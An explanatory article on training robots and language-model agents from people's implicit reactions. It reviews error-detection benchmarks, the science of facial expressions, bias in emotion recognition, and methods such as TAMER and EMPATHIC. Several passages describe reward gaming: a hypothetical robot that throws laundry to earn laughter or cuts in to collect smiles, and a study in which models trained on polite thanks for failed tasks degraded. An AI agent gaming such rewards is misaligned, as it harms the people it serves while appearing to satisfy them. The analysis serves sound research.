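In one of the 2025 competition's two tasks, an error meant that the user had visibly tried to interrupt or correct the robot, which happened in 3.33% of windows. The baseline of Cao and colleagues had an accuracy of 97%, about what a program would get by never raising an alarm. Run as if on a live stream, it caught 29% of the errors and raised 97 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.13. These figures fit nine errors caught out of 31, so about one alarm in 12 was correct. In the other task, which counted departures from the way the robot was designed to behave, the figures fit 34 errors caught out of 86, with 163 false alarms, so about one alarm in six was correct. The organisers had already adjusted both thresholds in response to the test results. Two teams later beat the baseline in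 each task.

Errors are often far more common in benchmarks than in real use. The recordings behind *REPAIR-Bench* (2026) resemble hospital use more than most, since they show 41 people fetching items with a robotic crash cart, but researchers made the robot fail in four of every five trials. In the test data of the 2026 competition, 87% of the clips showed someone watching a failure. With failures that common, the detector that was right in 32% of its alarms would be right in 98%. A more useful figure for buyers is the number of false alarms per hour in a setting like their own.

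### Delay, anticipation and competing causes

An alarm that really was set off by the robot still has to be matched to something the robot did. One way is to weigh every recent event in the log. Let *aᵢ* be the chance that an event like event *i* provokes a visible reaction, *g*(*d*) the probability density of a reaction coming *d* seconds after the event that causes it, and *b* the rate at which people show the same reaction for unrelated reasons. If someone reacts at time *t*, the probability that event *i*, at time *tᵢ*, was the cause is approximately

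*aᵢ g*(*t* − *tᵢ*) / (*b* + Σⱼ *aⱼ g*(*t* − *tⱼ*)).

Suppose the robot brakes sharply for a mop bucket and, four seconds later, turns in front of the porter's bed. One second after the turn, the camera records a frown. Braking provokes a frown 10% of the time, cutting in front of a bed does so 40% of the time, and people in this corridor frown about once a minute for other reasons. If frowns follow their causes by two seconds on average, with short delays the most common, there is an 85% chance that the turn caused the frown, a 3% chance that the braking did and a 12% chance that the cause was unrelated. If the average delay is 20 seconds, close to the average for the coffee robot's customers, the chance that the turn was the cause falls to 48% and the chance of an unrelated cause rises to 42%, so the same frown is much weaker evidence about the turn.

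A designer can estimate *b* by recording the corridor on days when the robot isn't there. Estimating *g* is harder, because the delay depends on the error.

Some delays are also negative, meaning that the reaction comes before the event. Viewers in the BAD study reacted to a wobbling robot before it fell, and the porter may likewise grimace as soon as the robot starts to swing out. A system that looks only for earlier causes will attribute the grimace to whatever the robot did before the swing, such as waiting at a door. Anticipation can also cause labelling errors in training data. Bremers and colleagues labelled frames by the time of the failure, so their network was trained with these early reactions labelled as neutral.

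Software can't yet infer much from people's faces as they anticipate an outcome. In the second track of the 2026 competition, 29 people watched videos that stopped just before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. Models had to infer each prediction from about two seconds of the person's face. Given one clip of someone expecting a good outcome and one of someone expecting a bad outcome, the baseline would tell which was which about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

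One error can also set off several reactions. *Signal or 'Noise'* reports that when a mistake by the coffee robot affected its later steps, people reacted again in about 64% of cases. A system that penalises the action closest to each reaction would then punish the robot repeatedly for one mistake, and some of the penalties would be for steps it had carried out correctly. After several errors, customers also speculated about what the robot would get wrong next, or jeered at it, and no single action causes remarks like these.

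Bremers and colleagues note that a model can only learn to tell a reaction to failure from an unrelated one if its training data include both. Their participants watched a video alone, a setting that produces few unrelated reactions. Recordings from a corridor would include many more, but someone would have to label them.

### Asking the person

A robot can also find out what caused a reaction by asking. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang tested a robot arm that did this while working with people on two tasks. In one, the participant built a bench and asked the arm for pipes. In the other, the participant told the arm which objects to pack into which box. The researchers programmed the arm to make two errors in each task, such as handing over the wrong pipe or putting a jar of nuts in with the office supplies.

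The system detected possible errors in two ways. One program tracked the participant's facial movements and flagged a possible error if more than half of a four-second window looked like a reaction. A language model classified what the participant said and flagged remarks that seemed to respond to an error without reporting it outright. The system then checked the robot's log and ignored the flag unless the arm was moving or had moved in the past three seconds. If the flag passed this check, the robot paused and asked a neutral question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" It never asked directly about an error, because the researchers did not want to suggest that it made many. Participants could also report an error at any time.

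Fourteen people worked with this system and 14 with one that relied entirely on its users' reports. In both tasks, the system that asked questions caught every error its users said they had seen. The other system caught every error in the bench task and 91.7% in the packing task.

| | Asking system | Reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, bench task | 8.98 s | 11.22 s |
| Average delay, packing task | 4.78 s | 6.74 s |
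| Satisfaction with error handling (median, out of 7) | 6.25 | 5 |
| Quality as a teammate (median, out of 7) | 5.22 | 4.44 |

The perfect detection rate depended heavily on users speaking up. Faces and indirect remarks led to 38.5% of the detections in the bench task and 53.8% in the packing task, and users reported the rest. Faces alone led to about 23% and 46%. Those shares might have been higher if users had not been allowed to report anything, since a spoken report could come before the face program had enough data. The face program was trained on people doing a different assembly task, so its results in packing are encouraging evidence that it can work on new people in a new task.

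The reported delays make the asking system look somewhat faster than it was, because the researchers measured them to the moment a face or a remark first raised suspicion, before the robot had asked its question and got an answer. Part of the improvement also came from the users, who in both tasks reported errors sooner to the robot that asked questions than to the one that didn't. The researchers say that participants took unnecessary questions well, but they don't say how many such questions the robot asked, so the system's false alarm rate is unknown.

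Checking the log is easy and can remove many false alarms. If an arm moves half the time and makes errors only while moving, the check removes half of the 95 false alarms in the earlier example and raises the share of correct alarms from 32% to 49%. It would help much less with a delivery robot, which moves nearly all the time. It would also discard the reactions of people waiting for a robot that has stopped in a doorway, because by then the robot has been still for more than three seconds. The packing task included an error of this type, a seven-second pause with a pair of earbuds in the gripper. A corridor robot needs a more specific list of events, such as crossing someone's path, braking hard or standing in the way.

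Users' answers can also be unreliable. When a user says that nothing is wrong, the system temporarily raises the threshold of its face program, which is sensible if the user is right. But one participant said they felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake, and another had not planned to report an error because the robot might be unable to fix it. If a user says "it's fine" out of politeness, the detector becomes less sensitive just after a real error. A more cautious design would wait for several such answers, preferably from different people, before changing the threshold.

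## How far a reaction can be read as a judgement

Suppose the software has correctly identified that the porter frowned because the robot turned in front of his bed. It still has to determine whether the frown means that the turn was bad and, if so, how bad. Most research on such questions concerns faces, and psychologists disagree about what faces show.

### Two views of the face

According to the basic-emotion view, each of a few emotions has a typical expression: people scowl when angry, smile when happy, and gasp with wide eyes when afraid. Its supporters expect exceptions, which they attribute to other processes, such as cultural rules about when to hide a feeling.

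The rival behavioural ecology view, held by Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), treats faces as tools for influencing other people. Their paper, *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, compares the two views. In their account, a scowl presses someone to give way and a smile invites them to play or be friendly, whatever the person making the face feels. On this view, a friend who smiles when asked about a film is commenting on the film rather than reporting an inner state.

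On this second view, the porter's face can still be useful to a robot's designer, who needs to know what he thinks of the turn rather than what emotion he feels. Patterson and colleagues say that "angry" faces often convey condemnation and "happy" ones approval. But they also hold that the meaning of a face depends on who is present and what those people want from each other, so the designer can't assign a fixed penalty to every scowl.

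*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) later put the average at 13% for complete expressions and 23% if partial ones count. The intensity of the expression correlated with that of the emotion at 0.30.

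Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) replied in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* that these data show a substantial association, larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had found in personality and social psychology. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a correlation of 0.30 is respectable support for a theory but means that the expression accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the emotion. That makes an expression weak evidence for a robot that has to judge one porter at a time.

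A designer also needs to know how often people scowl when they are not angry, and Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a passer-by is annoyed, and 22% of annoyed people scowl. If 2% of people who aren't annoyed also scowl, seeing a scowl raises the chance of annoyance to 92%. If 10% of them scowl, it rises only to 69%. A blank face is very weak evidence of approval, because it lowers the chance of annoyance only to 44% in the first case and 46% in the second.

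People are also poor judges of what their own faces show. Patterson and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants walked down a bare corridor to a laboratory. When they left by the same door, they found themselves in a small bright green room with a red chair. Almost all said that they had been surprised and had shown it, but only 5% made the standard "surprise" face.

People's facial expressions also depend on whether they have an audience. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* describes an experiment in which people made easily recognisable faces at smells when they knew someone was watching, and fewer when a hidden camera filmed them alone, although they rated the strong smells similarly. Barrett and colleagues review two field studies of judo winners. In one, only eight of 55 winners gave a full smile, which also wrinkles the eyes, and all eight were interacting with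 someone at the time.

It is unclear how far people treat a delivery robot as an audience. Supporters of the behavioural ecology view count cursing at a computer as social behaviour, so they can allow for people treating a robot as one. But counting such cases as social makes their view harder to refute. They can explain a face made in an empty room by an imagined audience, much as their opponents can explain a missing scowl by a rule about hiding anger.

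Faces may carry more information than the six standard expressions capture. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that, in 45,231 videos of people's reactions, 12 dimensions of facial expression distinguished emotional experiences. A model could learn patterns like these from data without assuming that a scowl means anger.

### Smiles of frustration

Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, asked 15 people to describe a frustrating experience and encouraged them to show the frustration. In 90% of cases they did not smile. The researchers then asked 27 other people to evaluate a web form. It rejected their answers, displayed a large timer and a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes, and ended with unsolvable puzzles. This time 90% smiled, even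 though they reported significant frustration.

The researchers then showed the same people a funny video of a baby to get delighted smiles for comparison. Human judges did worse than chance at recognising the frustrated smiles, while a classifier that tracked how each smile developed told the two kinds apart with 92% accuracy. According to Live Science's *Frustrated?*, delighted smiles often built up gradually, whereas frustrated ones appeared and faded quickly. But all the frustrated smiles came from one form and all the delighted ones from one video, so the classifier might do much worse in a corridor.

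A model trained on acted frustration, or on labels from people who saw only the faces, would have classified most of the people at the web form as happy. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, warn against confusing how observers respond to an expression with what the person making it feels. Labels are more trustworthy if they come from the person who made the expression, or from what that person did next.

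### Apologising to Laundrobot

In *Human strategies for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, a professional actor in mirrored sunglasses played Laundrobot, whose errors made people talk more. The 42 participants expected a "trainee robot" and told Laundrobot which of four baskets to put each of 12 items in. For 16 participants, the actor made no deliberate errors. For the other 26, he or she got six of the last eight items wrong, and then either helped to correct the mistake or waited for the participant to do it.

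Many participants seemed to blame themselves for the errors. They apologised, doubted their own instructions and laughed nervously. Participants said "sorry" 31 times on items with an error and 15 times on the rest, and "please" 420 and 244 times respectively. Some of the extra "pleases" probably came from having to repeat the request. Software that treated polite words as approval would have rewarded the errors.

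Other participants tried to teach Laundrobot by speaking louder, explaining what had gone wrong, or calling out "No, not that one" before the item fell. Some showed no immediate reaction that the researchers could see in their faces or bodies, but repeated the instruction more loudly or in more detail. One eventually offered to pick the item up for Laundrobot. These people's later actions were more informative than their faces or body language. The researchers mostly illustrate these patterns with individual cases rather than counts. Laundrobot was also played by a person in sunglasses, and people probably apologise more readily to a person than to a cart.

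### Amusement, novelty and habituation

Participants laughed 133 times in the laundry study, more often when Laundrobot made an error. One laughed after it threw a piece of clothing at them, and explained, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket". A robot rewarded for laughter could therefore increase its reward by throwing laundry at people. Treating laughter as disapproval is also unreliable, because people laugh at robots that are working properly, as the coffee robot's customers did.

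Some of that laughter comes from novelty. In a pilot for the web form experiment, Hoque and colleagues noticed that people felt awkward when they first had to look at the camera, and either laughed from embarrassment or answered very briefly. The researchers added a second question to help participants relax, and advise others to allow for this "first expression" effect. A hospital could ignore staff members' reactions during their first few encounters with the robot, but this wouldn't work for the many visitors who will meet it only once.

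Habituation can instead weaken reactions. One of Laundrobot's participants laughed, smiled and bent towards it at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". The researchers suggest that such people had accepted the errors or resigned themselves to them. In the corridor example without false alarms, training favours cutting in when *p*, the chance of a registered reaction, is below 1/3. If habituation lowers *p* from 0.4 to 0.3, training starts to favour cutting in, even if people still dislike it just as much.

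### Moods from elsewhere, and culture

A scowl can also have nothing to do with what the person is looking at. Patterson and colleagues imagine asking a friend about the weather and getting a scowl, which might be about the weather, the question, or yesterday's argument. Barrett and colleagues note that people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. In a hospital, many visitors are worried before the robot appears, and some corridors have more worried visitors than others. A robot penalized for unhappy faces could learn to avoid the intensive care unit. Comparing a person's face before and after the robot comes into view would remove some of this error.

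Cultures seem to differ less in which expressions people make than in how strongly they show or hide them. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that people produce largely the same expressions across cultures, with some variation. At the 2004 Olympics, for example, winners from different countries made similar faces, and so did losers. In an experiment with stressful films, however, Japanese participants covered negative feelings with a smile when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while Americans did not change their expressions. Staff may also hide negative feelings when a senior doctor is walking beside them.

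The culture of the people who label the recordings can affect their labels too. Patterson and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed "fear" face as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania read emotions from faces in a universal way. A hospital whose patients and staff come from many countries shouldn't rely on labels made by people from only one of them.

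### Software that misreads some groups more than others

Software can be less accurate for some groups even when their members react in the same way. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, includes a 2018 test of two commercial services on photographs of professional basketball players. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. One of them, Face++, rated Black players as angrier even after the tester accounted for how much the players smiled.

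Newer systems still differ in accuracy between ethnic groups. *MetaEmo* reports an emotion recognition model's accuracy on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors, as 89.6% for Caucasian, 84.7% for African American, 83.3% for Hispanic and 81.2% for Asian performers. The model's error rate was nearly twice as high for Asian performers as for Caucasian ones (18.8% against 10.4%). The researchers say Asian performers express emotion with more restraint, but Caucasian performers also make up a larger share of the data.

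A model that recognises expressions accurately can still be biased, so choosing the most accurate one doesn't solve the problem. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared seven such models and found that the two most biased, ViT and CLIP (a vision-language model, which learns from images together with text), were often at least as accurate as the others. All four datasets it examined were also biased, most notably by race.

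A general-purpose vision-language model asked whether a bystander looks annoyed may be biased by the person's skin colour or facial features. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found that such models tend to attribute negative traits to people with darker skin and positive traits to people with lighter skin. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged people's competence and trustworthiness from their facial features. These studies measured judgements of character rather than of passing expressions, but they give designers good reason to test for the same bias in judgements of annoyance.

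In the corridor example, misreadings like these would change how the robot treats people. If the software finds anger in calm faces, the robot loses points for as long as it stays near those people, so it learns to hurry past them rather than to be more considerate. If the software misses a group's real frowns, the robot loses fewer points for cutting in on that group. With *p* at 0.4 for one group and 0.3 for another, and no false alarms, training would favour patience with the first group and cutting in on the second. The robot could learn this without recognising anyone's race, because different people use different corridors at different times of day.

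### Thanks for work that failed

Even when a person reacts sincerely and the software reads her correctly, her judgement can also be wrong because she doesn't know what the agent did. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with small language models rather than robots. A model attempted 30 tasks each day, simulated users reacted, and the model trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In the experiments on user reactions, the judge was a separate model, unchanged during the run, that saw the user's request and reaction but not the result.

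One set of tasks took place in a simulated online shop. Users knew whether they had got the right product, but some gave up politely. After the model failed to buy any shoes, one user said that was "perfectly fine", thanked it for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction its top score. Three of five runs learned from between one and three such farewells on the first night, and their test scores fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100 and never recovered. Runs that learned from the true outcomes averaged 62.

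Kongsilp then built a judge that scores a reaction only after classifying it as a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, the new judge mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the old one, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59% instead of 70%). After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 of runs trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were real successes. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the runs trained on true outcomes, but Kongsilp did not establish whether this caused the decline.

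A larger judge might not have avoided the first problem. Kongsilp used a model with 32 billion parameters, more than 50 times the size of the judge, to write and label training examples. The model mislabelled about half of its own politely unhappy and sarcastic remarks as approval.

In the other set of tasks, a customer service agent changed bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customers could not see. Customers often thanked it sincerely after it failed. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger of the two models Kongsilp trained completed 25% of the airline test tasks at the start and 2% after 30 days. When the same model learned from true outcomes, its completion rate on these tasks rose from 28% to 35%, though its overall score fell in both cases.

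Kongsilp concludes that a system should trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. The evidence comes from simulated users and small models, and in the shop the models learned little more than to complete a purchase. But the reasoning applies equally to a delivery robot. The porter can tell whether the robot cut in front of his bed. Neither he nor the nurse who thanks it as it leaves can tell whether the samples reached the laboratory on time, so the hospital needs the laboratory's records to check that.

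### People who know the robot is learning

Laundrobot's participants believed they were working with a trainee, so some of their raised voices and explanations were meant to teach rather than to complain. People who know that a robot adapts to them can also use their reactions to get what they want. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* reviews negotiation research in which an opponent's happy or angry expression influenced how much people conceded. A robot penalized for every frown may be even easier to influence.

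Suppose the porters discover that a week of scowling makes the robot wait for them at every junction. Scowling has no downside for them, so a porter whom the robot barely inconveniences has as much reason to scowl as one who had to stop a bed. The robot can still learn that porters want priority, but not how much each delay matters to them. Visitors who don't know about the trick lose influence, and the laboratory waits longer for its samples.

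The notices that EU law requires could lead more people to exaggerate their reactions, by telling them that software is analysing those reactions. The notices could also lead staff to keep a straight face, if they suspect that managers will see the recordings. Reactions that take effort, such as stopping a heavy bed, are harder to exaggerate than a scowl. If scowls become more frequent while the robot's log shows no increase in close passes or hard stops, people may be scowling for effect, or they may have lost patience.

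### Telling the meanings apart

A second observation can often narrow down what a reaction means, and many of the observations below need only the robot's log or an ordinary camera.

| Reaction | Plausible meanings | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | Approval, politeness, frustration, amusement | How quickly it appears and fades; whether the person then has to correct the robot |
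| Laugh | Amusement at an error, embarrassment, a companion's joke | What the robot had just done; whether this is the person's first encounter with it; whether companions are talking |
| Scowl | Disapproval, concentration, worry about something else, an attempt to make the robot give way | The person's face before the robot came into view; whether they had to stop or swerve |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear, surprise, a threat | The robot's speed and distance; whether the person backs away or steps forward |
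| "Thank you" | Approval of the result, thanks for trying, a way to end the exchange | Whether the person could see the result; whether they ask again or do the job themselves |
| "Sorry" | Self-blame, courtesy, an apology for being in the way | Whether the robot had followed its instructions; who was blocking whom |
| Raised voice | Anger, teaching, a noisy corridor | Whether the words repeat or explain an instruction; the background noise level |
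| No visible reaction | Satisfaction, composure, not having noticed | Which way the head was turned; whether the person repeats an instruction |
| Weaker reactions than last month | Better driving, habituation, resignation | The number of close passes in the log; how newcomers react to the same behaviour |

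## Turning reactions into a reward and training on it

In the corridor example, the robot loses 3 points for every registered reaction, whether a porter rolled his eyes or had to pull a moving bed to a stop. A designer who wants a better number has to decide whether it comes from a hand-written rule or a learned one, and whether it represents an immediate reward or something longer-term. The designer also has to decide whether to train the robot while people react or afterwards, and whether to use reactions alone or add explicit feedback.

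### A fixed rule or a learned mapping

Early systems asked people to provide the reward directly. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches the agent and presses a button for good or bad. The software learns a function *H*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the feedback that action *a* would get in situation *s*, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) replaced the button with a camera and a classifier that sorted the user's expression into one of eight categories. Happiness counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. A small car robot learned to navigate a maze from this feedback, even though the classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. This was a demonstration, and the researchers give no figures for how much the facial feedback helped.

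In their other experiments, which used simulated feedback, adding the feedback directly to the task reward sped up learning when it arrived immediately, but lost its advantage when it came a step or two late. DQN-TAMER therefore learns two functions, *H* for feedback and *Q* for the long-term task reward, and picks the action with the highest α_q *Q* + α_h *H*. It multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, so a robot making 30 decisions a second would halve the influence of feedback in about four minutes. The decay suits a maze, where feedback only helps the robot find the exit sooner, but in a corridor it would fade out the only part of the reward that reflects the porter's bed.

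A fixed rule is easy to write and inspect, but this one treats every smile as approval. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2021), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, learned the rule from data. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 pressed keys to give positive or negative feedback to an agent learning to play a Mario game, while a camera filmed their faces. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from a person's face which kind of feedback they had given.

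| Condition | Accuracy of the predicted feedback |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% |
| Told that their expressions would also train the agent | 70% |
| With a competition | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Guessing would have been right about half the time. Li and colleagues then simulated agents that learned from the predicted feedback alone. In the first three conditions, these agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, the agent scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it learned from the actual key presses. So faces were useful when people were competing and had a reason to exaggerate. All the visitors were also teaching the agent on purpose.

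Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used the facial expressions of people who were only looking at sketches as feedback for Sketch RNN, a program that draws simple pictures of things such as cats and crabs. In a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches, viewers showed more contentment and amusement at sketches they rated higher (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55) and less concentration and sadness (−0.58 and −0.41). The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches, measuring each expression against that person's average. A second network learned to predict which sketches would draw pleased expressions, and a third steered Sketch RNN towards producing more like them.

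New viewers preferred the retrained program's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%. These choices are better evidence than extra smiles would have been, because the retrained program drew cats with larger, smiling faces, and people may smile back at a cat without thinking it well drawn. Some viewers also smiled at scribbles, at the idea of an AI drawing, or at their own face on the screen, and their expressions became sadder as the session went on. The program still improved, probably because these errors partly averaged out. The task was also easier than a robot's, since each reaction came while the viewer was looking at one finished sketch.

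### EMPATHIC

The main obstacle to learning a mapping from reactions to rewards is the lack of labels. A camera can record a person's face, but nobody knows what reward to assign to the expression. Cui and colleagues got around this by choosing a task with known rewards and paying observers according to the agent's score, so that the observers would want the agent to earn high rewards.

They start from the Markov decision process ⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *d*₀, γ⟩, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of the possible states *S* and actions *A*, the probabilities *T* of moving from one state to another, the reward function *R*, the probabilities *d*₀ of the starting states, and a discount γ for later rewards. In the new problem, which they call learning from implicit human feedback, *R* is replaced by *R*ᴴ, the reward function of a person H, which the agent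 never sees. The agent instead receives observations from a set *X*ᴴ, such as video of the person's face, which can arrive at any time. A function Ξ gives the probability of each observation, given *R*ᴴ and what the agent has done. The agent still has to maximise the expected return E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ], but the rewards *r*ₜ come from *R*ᴴ.

For the delivery robot, *R*ᴴ would include how much the porter minds having to stop. Ξ would cover the steps from what he sees to what the camera records. Cui and colleagues assume that *R*ᴴ stays constant, while reactions to a given action can change with the person's expectations.

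EMPATHIC has two stages. First, a network learns a reaction mapping, a function that estimates reward from recorded reactions. The mapping then supplies feedback in a task where the agent doesn't get the true reward.

**Collecting the data.** Seventeen people, most of them computer science students, watched a simulated bus drive around an 8×8 grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Each observer received $12 in poker chips, spent $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions, and gained or lost a dollar for every point the bus did. The bus repeatedly chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, so it made many mistakes that lost the observers money. The researchers said only that they were recording the observers' reactions for research.

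**Checking that faces help.** Six of the researchers first tried the network's task themselves. They watched an observer's face beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object by reward. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, and guessing averages 0. The six averaged 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. Five scored above zero, but only one was reliably better than chance, with a τ of 0.57 (about 78% of pairs). The faces contained usable information, but most of the six could not extract much of it.

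EMPATHIC uses the program OpenFace to measure head position and facial action units in each frame of video, at 30 frames per second. It combines neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement, and detects nods and head shakes from how fast the head moves back and forth. The best version of its network used 13 of these combined frames, starting at the event. The network processes face and head data separately at first, then together, and outputs a probability for each of the three rewards. It receives no information about the game, so that it can also work on other tasks.

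Training minimises the loss

*L* = −*y* · log softmax(*z*) − λ₁ *y*_bin · log softmax(*z*_bin) + λ₂ ‖*a* − *o*‖₂.

*z* holds the network's raw scores for the three rewards, softmax turns them into probabilities, and *y* marks the true reward. The first term is large when the network gives the true reward a low probability. The second term applies the same penalty after merging −1 and −5 into a single "negative" class, so mistaking a crash for a new passenger increases the loss more than mistaking it for a roadblock. The third compares the network's predictions *o* about gestures, such as smiles, frowns and eye-rolls, with labels *a* that two researchers added by hand. The best weights were λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1.

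On new sessions with the same observers, the network ranked the objects significantly better than guessing (*p* = 0.002). It also did so without the hand-made gesture labels, though the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.02).

### Reward, value or ranking

EMPATHIC's network predicts reward, meaning how good or bad the latest event was. A system can instead treat a reaction as a judgment of an action and all its consequences, as TAMER does. The difference matters because an agent adds up rewards. If a visitor smiles whenever the robot gives way to her, and the robot gets a point per smile, it can get more points by repeatedly pulling out in front of her and giving way. TAMER's agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and never sums the predictions, so it has less incentive to create such situations. But TAMER assumes that people can foresee the consequences of the actions they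 judge, and the porter often can't.

Cui and colleagues also tried to predict longer-term quantities from faces, including the total reward an action would lead to, whether it was the best action available, and its advantage (how much better it was than usual). The networks memorised the training data and never beat a program that always predicted the average. The researchers suspect this is because a face looks nearly the same from one step to the next, while the correct label can change completely. Rewarded events are further apart, so they are easier to match to a reaction. In a corridor, a network will probably learn to recognise that the robot has just cut someone off well before it can recognise that the robot's current course will lead to problems.

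Even the immediate reward was only partly visible in people's gestures. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, but smiles, which made up a large share of the gestures, followed neither in particular. Individual gestures also looked much the same after a loss of 1 point as after a loss of 5. A designer who needs to know how serious an incident was should use data from the robot's log, such as how long the bed stood still.

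One noisy prediction is a poor basis for changing a robot's behaviour, so EMPATHIC's agent uses many of them to work out which reward function the observer has in mind. There are six ways to assign the rewards +6, −1 and −5 to the three kinds of object. For each assignment *m*, an event *q* and a reaction *x*, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*m* | *q*, *x*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *x*, *m*) *P*(*m*).

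Suppose the six assignments start with a probability of 1/6 each. The bus picks up a passenger, and the network estimates from the observer's face that the reward was +6 with probability 0.6, −1 with probability 0.3 and −5 with probability 0.1. The agent multiplies the probabilities of the two assignments that give passengers +6 by 0.6, the two that give them −1 by 0.3, and the two that give them −5 by 0.1. It then rescales the six probabilities to total 1, so each assignment in the first pair has a probability of 0.30, each in the second 0.15, and each in the third 0.05. The agent then behaves as if the most probable assignment were true, and updates again at the next event.

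A single misread face does little harm this way, but the designer has to list the possible orderings in advance, and their number grows from six for three kinds of event to more than 3.6 million for ten. Of the starting beliefs Cui and colleagues tried, the agent had the most trouble recovering from one that put 90% probability on an ordering with the two penalties swapped. They recommend starting with equal probabilities unless there is a good reason not to.

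The rule also needs a correction when some kinds of event are much rarer than others in the training data. The bus's random choices should have kept the three kinds roughly equal, but most robots in corridors behave well most of the time. Suppose 5% of the training events were bad, and the network sees a frown and puts the probability of a bad event at 0.3. That is six times the usual 0.05, while the 0.7 left for a good event is about three-quarters of the usual 0.95. The frown is therefore about eight times as likely after a bad event as after a good one, and the update should use that ratio instead of 0.3 and 0.7.

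### When three smiles count as one

Multiplying probabilities like this assumes that each reaction is independent evidence. Suppose a hospital has changed how its robot passes people and thinks there is a 50% chance that people like the change. Someone passing the robot smiles with probability 0.6 if people like the change and 0.4 if they don't. One smile multiplies the odds that they like it by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises the chance from 50% to 60%. Three independent smiles multiply the odds by 1.5³ = 3.375, which raises the chance to 3.375/4.375, or about 77%.

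Now suppose the three people are friends, and two of them smile only because the first one did. Their smiles add no evidence, so the chance that people like the change is still 60%. If the first was smiling at a joke, it goes back to 50%. Often the robot won't know why people smiled. Suppose it is equally likely that the other two copied the first and that all three smiled independently. The probability of three smiles is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.408 if people like the change and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.232 if they don't, so the chance that they like it is about 64%.

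Software can make the same mistake with a single person. If a smile spans 20 overlapping windows of video and the program counts each one separately, it will report 99.97% confidence when the evidence supports only 60%. The simplest fix is to count each encounter once, however many people or windows it includes.

### Training live or from recordings

Cui and colleagues tested their mapping both ways. In the live test, ten new people each watched the bus for one session while it updated its estimates and changed its behaviour. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, its final estimate was that passengers were probably the most valuable, which random guessing would get right a third of the time. It reached high confidence in this estimate in only three sessions.

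Because the live test took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, Cui and colleagues tested their friends at home, without paying them or letting them drive the bus first. The researchers suspect that this made the results worse. If so, the mapping may not need observers with money at stake once it has been trained, although friends helping with an experiment still care somewhat about how it goes.

The test on recordings used video of 14 of the original observers watching a real robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin, again with pay that depended on its success. The mapping, trained only on reactions to the bus, scored how positive the reaction looked at each moment. The researchers averaged these scores over each movement, then over everyone who had watched it, and ranked the eight movements by the result. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true one. That is encouraging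 for transfer to a new task, but the training data included the same people, and a robot passing a single visitor would have only that person's reactions to use instead of an average over 14 people.

These tests differ from a hospital most in how closely people watch the agent. In the first stage, observers sat alone in a room with nothing to do but watch an agent win or lose their money. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people are usually busy with their own tasks. A hospital could get closer to real conditions by paying volunteers based on how fast they push beds along a mock corridor. Being cut off by the robot would cost them money, so the designers would still have labels, but the volunteers would be busy with something other than the robot.

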